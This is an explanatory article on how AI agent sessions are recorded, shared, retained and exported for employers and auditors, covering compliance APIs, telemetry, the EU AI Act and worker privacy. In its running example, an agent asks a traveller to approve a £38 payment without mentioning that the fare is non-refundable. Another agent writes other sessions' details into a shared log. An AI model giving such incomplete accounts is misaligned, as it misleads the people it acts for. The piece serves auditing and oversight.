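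GitHub comes closer with Copilot CLI, its terminal agent. Users can share a session as view-only with others who have access to the repository, so roughly the same people can see the log and the code. Committing the transcript to the repository would also do this, but it would put a copy on every colleague's machine, and deleting the file later wouldn't remove it from the project's history.

### Shared links

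A shared link is the easiest way to show someone a run, but often the least complete. OpenAI lets users share a single ChatGPT response, which shows only the answer, or a whole conversation. A shared conversation may include images and uploaded files, but OpenAI doesn't promise that it will include tool calls or an activity history, so the recipient may still be unable to tell which pages the agent opened.

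Anyone who has a link shared from a personal account can open it, and the link doesn't expire. Messages the user adds later are left out unless she updates the link. If she deletes the link, it stops working, but a recipient who has continued the conversation in his own account keeps his copy. The link is anonymous by default, but readers can still see her name if it appears in the conversation.

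Some services share much more of a run. Traces' *let's see if this convo is locally stored* is a public page showing a Claude Cowork session, including tool calls and text that reads like the model's reasoning. The user had asked whether the conversation was stored on the computer. To find out, the agent listed the user's other sessions, and the page shows the start of that list and the total, 127.

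A second person can check that run well because they can see the tool's output. But the user's harmless question led the agent to put information about other sessions into the record. Anyone who shares a full log needs to read the tool's output as well as their own messages, though people tend not to read long logs.

### Keeping more or leaking less

Claude Code saves anything that passes through a tool in the transcript. Anthropic warns that if the agent reads a file of passwords, the transcript will contain those passwords. Claude Code doesn't encrypt transcripts, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them, so anyone who obtains the folder can read them.

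Keeping more sessions makes such a leak more harmful. A programmer who runs 20 sessions a week has about 86 on her machine under the 30-day rule, and about 1,040 after a year without it. A thief would get all of them, even though the programmer may only ever need one of the older ones to find out how a bug got in.

The record also contains other people's information. The agent that reproduced the delivery fault changed the address on order 1182. If a team tests on copies of real orders, the log may contain the home address of a customer who doesn't know the log exists. An email-sorting agent stores messages from people who never chose to use it.

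Anthropic suggests shortening the retention period, turning off transcripts and forbidding the agent to read credential files. The first two limit what a leak can expose, but they also leave users with less of a record. The third keeps passwords out of the log and leaves the rest intact, so it is the better first step, although such rules have failed before.

Software can also remove secrets from a copy before it leaves the machine. Anthropic says that when a user agrees to share a transcript after the survey, Claude Code removes text that matches known patterns for keys and tokens but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Pattern matching suits keys, which often have a fixed form, but it would miss the customer's address.

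A product could instead keep different parts of the record for different periods. The names of the files and pages an agent opened take up little space and answer the second person's question, so it might keep them for a year and delete the contents after a month. Six weeks after a run, a programmer could still see that the agent never opened discounts.py. But the traveller needs the words "no refund" from inside the page, and those would have been deleted. The names can also be sensitive, for example when a page belongs to a cancer clinic.

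## What can employers and auditors obtain?

Suppose the traveller bought her £38 ticket for a work trip. The trip is cancelled, the train company refuses a refund, and someone in her employer's finance department asks how this happened. She can show them the receipt and the agent's messages. If her employer pays for a business plan for the agent, its administrators may be able to get a much fuller record without her help.

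Companies that sell agents to organisations offer three kinds of record, though not always on the same plan. An event log records actions such as signing in or starting a session, along with who took them and when, but leaves out the content. A content export contains the prompts, replies and tool calls. Authorised staff retrieve it through a compliance interface, an API made for legal, security and audit work. Live telemetry consists of short reports that the agent's software sends to the customer's own systems while it works. OpenAI and Anthropic both send these using OpenTelemetry, a standard format that many monitoring tools can read.

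### One payment in three records

These invented entries show what each record might contain about the ticket. The event log has one line:

```
9 Nov 14:02:10  session_started  user: traveller@example.com
```

The content export includes the payment itself:

```
9 Nov 14:06:31  tool: click   input: "Pay £38"
                result: "Booked. 18:15 Leeds to London. Saver fare, no refund."
```

Telemetry splits the same click into a decision and a result:

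```
9 Nov 14:06:29  tool_decision  prompt: 5c1e  tool: click  approved by: user
9 Nov 14:06:31  tool_result    prompt: 5c1e  tool: click  success: yes  time: 1.9 s
```

The telemetry records that the traveller approved the payment, so the finance department could wrongly conclude that she knowingly bought a non-refundable ticket. The content export would also show that the agent asked "Buy the 18:15 ticket for £38?" without mentioning the type of fare.

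| Question after the incident | Event log | Content export | Telemetry without content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the run, and when? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did she ask for? | No | Yes | No |
| Which fares did the site offer? | No | Yes, if the agent received the page as text | No |
| Did she approve the payment? | No | Yes, if the agent asked in the conversation | Yes |
| What did the agent tell her before she approved it? | No | Yes, if it asked in the conversation | No |
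| Why did the agent choose the Saver fare? | No | Only what the agent wrote about it | No |

The employer may be able to check the agent's choice better than the traveller can. She never saw the £61 Flex fare, but the export could include it in the text of the search results. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* (November 2026) describes two limits that could still keep the fare out. The export replaces images with a placeholder, so it would lack the fares if the agent read them from a screenshot. By default, it also cuts off each piece of text from a tool after 10,000 bytes, and the Flex fare might come after that point. An administrator can raise this limit to about a megabyte. The export never includes the model's thinking.

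Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says that current versions of the desktop app send only metadata in their telemetry unless the company changes a setting on its devices to add content. Even with that change, tasks that an employee starts on the web or in the mobile app send only metadata.

### Agents on the employee's own computer

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Claude Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. It told companies not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed audit trails.

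That warning is out of date for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that added both products. By November, the export covered Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' machines, as well as Claude's Chrome extension and its add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software. Companies on the cheaper Team plan can still get only telemetry for Cowork.

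Several kinds of session remain outside the export:

- Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud
- Claude Code sessions where the employee signs in with an API key, or reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft
- sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will keep no data

An auditor can retrieve what an agent did on a programmer's laptop but not what the same agent did on Anthropic's servers. This is surprising, because Anthropic runs those servers itself.

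The sign-in method also matters for OpenAI's export, which covers Codex only when people sign in through ChatGPT. OpenAI closes this gap on its own staff's machines by requiring a ChatGPT login (OpenAI, 2026).

A company also has to turn recording on before it needs the records. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators, warns that sessions from before the Compliance API was enabled can't be added later. If the company enables it only after the finance department asks its question, the records won't include the ticket session.

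### What the business plans include

Anthropic's basic event log records little about agents. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an Enterprise owner can export the past 180 days of events, with the person, time, IP address and device for each. The listed events include signing in, uploading a file and creating a conversation, but not starting an agent. The Compliance API's feed covers many more event types, over 300 according to Anthropic's *Activities*, and Anthropic keeps the feed for six years.

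The Compliance API lists the sessions of agents on employees' machines, with the user, product and times for each. An administrator can open any session to get its transcript. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years unless the company has set its own period. A programmer's local copy of a Claude Code session lasts 30 days by default, so the employer can still read the session years after the local copy is gone.

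OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for only 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Governance* (May 2026), the logs for Codex include the prompt, response, user, time, model and number of tokens. Elastic, whose software imports these logs, also lists tool calls (September 2026). Elastic describes a separate log for workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT. That log covers the agents' runs, memory use and calls to connected services.

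Six weeks after an agent changed the delivery-fee code, a company using Claude Code could still look up the session. A company using Codex could do so only if it had copied the log into its own storage in time.

Browser agents have been harder to audit. In July 2026, a month before it withdrew the Atlas browser, OpenAI told business customers that Atlas sent nothing to its compliance logs. Cloud tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, send no telemetry from a device, according to Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs*, so Speakeasy relies on the compliance log to monitor them. The log lets a company observe the tasks but not block them as they happen.

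Some vendors market traces as audit material. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, gives customers a trace of each agent run, a timeline with inputs, outputs, errors and timestamps. UiPath's *Agent traces* recommends using these for debugging and for preparing audit reports. UiPath keeps traces for 90 days by default, and an administrator can cut this to seven days or one. If somebody leaves feedback on any step, UiPath keeps the whole trace until they remove the feedback. Traces older than 90 days are therefore mostly from runs that someone commented on, so they are a poor sample for judging how the agent usually behaves.

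Companies often read these records through other software. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* says that Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, can show activity from Claude alongside that from Microsoft's Copilot. Its description of Purview mentions Claude's activity feed and chats but not Cowork or Claude Code sessions, so a company that uses Purview would have to check whether those sessions appear there.

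| Record and date of the description | Agents covered | Contents | Kept for | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, audit log, undated | No agent runs among the listed events | Person, event, time, address, device | Export covers 180 days | Enterprise |
| Anthropic, local sessions, November 2026 | Cowork, Claude Code, Chrome extension and office add-ins on employees' machines | Prompts, replies, tool calls, text results | Six years by default | Enterprise |
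| Anthropic, cloud sessions, November 2026 | Cowork started on the web or a phone; Claude in Slack | The same | No default period | Enterprise |
| Anthropic, telemetry, undated | Cowork | Tools used, success, approvals, cost; content optional | The company decides | Team, Enterprise |
| OpenAI and Elastic, compliance logs, May to September 2026 | Codex with a ChatGPT login; workspace agents | Prompts, replies, tool calls | Up to 30 days | Enterprise; Codex logs also on Edu |
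| OpenAI, telemetry, May 2026 | Codex | Prompts, approvals, tool results, network decisions | The company decides | Not specified |
| UiPath, traces, undated | UiPath agents | Steps, inputs, outputs, errors | 90 days by default | Not specified |

### Is the record good evidence?

An auditor needs to know whether a log is complete, whether anyone could have altered it, and whether it attributes each action to the right person or agent.

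Anthropic assembles local transcripts from the requests that reach its servers, without installing monitoring software on the employee's machine. It says the transcripts cover what Claude received and returned, "not what occurred on the device". Like a local log, they can therefore miss what a script did.

Employers and auditors can conclude very little from a missing record. Anthropic's software returns the same error whether a session never existed, belongs to another organisation, has expired, or falls under a no-retention agreement. Within a transcript, the label "not captured" can also cover content that Anthropic has but leaves out of the export under its own policies.

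Anthropic applies the retention period to each request separately, so a long session expires gradually, usually starting with the user's original instruction. An auditor who opens a partly expired session could see the agent's later actions without the request that explains them.

Collection can fail too. A company that copies sessions into an archive might request everything since the last check each hour. Anthropic warns that this can permanently miss a session whose last request was still being processed, and advises overlapping the periods by a few minutes. Cowork's telemetry has another weakness because, by default, it comes from the employee's device over that device's connection. Its events carry sequence numbers, which would normally reveal a missing event, but Anthropic restarts the count when a paused session resumes, so a repeated or lower number is not a sign of tampering.

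Records that the provider stores are harder for an employee to change than a transcript on her laptop. OpenAI describes its log files as "immutable", and Anthropic's compliance interface doesn't let anyone edit or delete a session. But if Claude starts a cloud session from a chat, deleting the chat also deletes the session, and the employer can't recover its transcript through the Compliance API. An employee could therefore erase the record of a cloud run this way, but not the employer's copy of a local run.

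Protecting a record against later changes also doesn't make the original entry true. When an agent's software resends the earlier conversation, a modified version of that software could insert a reply that Claude never wrote. Anthropic compares the resent replies with the ones it recorded and marks any it can't match as unverified. It has no similar way to check what a tool found on the employee's machine. If the software reports that a page said "refundable", the transcript will include that word even if the page didn't.

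Attribution is the hardest of the three. When an employee types a prompt on her own computer, the session carries her user ID. But the record of a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud attributes it to an agent and lists the person who started it in a separate field. An investigator who filters the cloud sessions by the employee's ID will miss every scheduled task she set up. The record also omits the task's name and schedule.

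The transcript may also make it look as if an employee wrote text that she didn't. Claude Code reads instruction files that a team keeps with its project, and Anthropic's export presents the text of these files as ordinary user content. Text from add-on skills can appear the same way. If a colleague wrote "always choose the cheapest option" in such a file, an auditor could take it for the employee's own instruction.

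Telemetry helps with part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both record approval decisions, and Anthropic's events distinguish an action the user approved from one that went ahead under existing permissions. This would matter to the traveller, whose bank statement and booking account look the same whether she or the agent clicked "Pay".

Ordinary security software can detect that a program started or a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. When this software raises an alert about Codex at OpenAI, an AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls, the approvals and the network decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team. This saves the team from reading long logs, but a model has again selected what people see first. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the agent's analysis is right.

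### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, which is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity. In the train example, that would be the traveller's employer. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

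None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (July 2026), reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

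An ordinary coding or browser agent falls outside these rules because the Act classifies systems by their purpose. Buying train tickets and fixing delivery charges are not on its list of high-risk uses. If the same employer used its browser agent to rank job applicants, that would probably count as recruitment, which is on the list. The employer could then take on the provider's duties too, because under Article 25 an organisation becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose from a general one to a high-risk one. The Act exempts some narrow, low-risk tasks in the listed fields, but not systems that profile people.

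OpenAI's default period of 30 days and UiPath's of 90 are both shorter than six months, so a company in that position would need to export the logs and store them itself.

These articles require providers and deployers to keep logs but don't give the end user a right to them. Other provisions let the authorities request the logs. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions about them. A rejected applicant might use it to get an explanation, but not the log, and it doesn't help the recruiter who delegated the ranking to the agent.

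Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, comes closest. It lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The traveller's prompts and booking would qualify. The list of fares she didn't buy is less clearly about her, so she might receive her prompts and booking but not the record of the £61 ticket.

Shi and DiFranzo's August 2026 framework recommends more than the Act requires, although it has no legal force. It follows a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The records from each stage should refer to the same action, so that anyone affected can identify what they are disputing. For the £38 payment, the employer might have good records of the permission and the action. But nobody independent of the agent compared the fare with the request, and the traveller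 has no way to get a refund.

Such gaps were common in the 63 papers and documents Shi and DiFranzo examined. Only four clearly described independent validation, and one described a way to contest an action. Shi and DiFranzo regard a log as evidence to be used in a procedure that holds someone responsible, not as the procedure itself.

### The same record watches the employee

An employer who can investigate the agent can also read what the employee typed. Anthropic doesn't mask web addresses, passwords or personal data in its transcripts. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* explains that the export includes messages from chats an employee has locked with a PIN, because the PIN only controls access inside ChatGPT. Someone who locked a chat about an illness might reasonably have expected more privacy.

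Employers can also use these records to compare people. OpenAI's dashboard for Codex includes a table that ranks users by measures such as credits, tokens and current streak. OpenAI leaves out lines of code because counting them can encourage the wrong behaviour, but ranking by tokens could do the same, since a programmer could move up the table by giving the agent longer tasks than necessary.

Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, which found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Resistance could make the log less useful as evidence, because employees who feel watched may switch to personal accounts, where the employer has no record of their work.

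The simplest safeguard is to collect less. Cowork's telemetry leaves out prompts and replies by default, but it still includes the paths of the folders an employee connects and, on Anthropic's own service, her email address. A folder name like "Tribunal claim" reveals a good deal by itself. Anthropic suggests that employers remove such details when the data reaches their systems.

Another safeguard is to limit who can read the content. In UiPath, staff without permission to view logs may see a step's name and type but not its full details. Anthropic recommends having a named person review Claude's records regularly, because the records only work as a control if someone reads them. Regular reading is the most intrusive way to use them, however. A company could instead monitor the metadata and open a transcript only to investigate an incident. Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views for different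 readers, all linked to one source record. The finance department could then see the payment without seeing the traveller's other requests.

Deleting transcripts sooner protects employees from someone searching through years of their work, but it can also remove evidence in their favour. Anthropic applies one retention period to the whole organisation, so if one team's rules require deletion after 30 days, every team loses its transcripts on that schedule.

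The AI Act adds some protection for workers by classing AI that monitors and evaluates their performance and behaviour as high-risk. A tool that rates programmers from a coding agent's logs could fall into this category, although the agent itself does not. From December 2027, an employer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using such a high-risk tool.

These safeguards don't give the employee a copy of the record. The export would help the traveller in the dispute over the £38 because it contains her request for a refundable ticket and the agent's incomplete question. But only someone with the company's access key can retrieve it, so she would have to ask the employer she is in dispute with.
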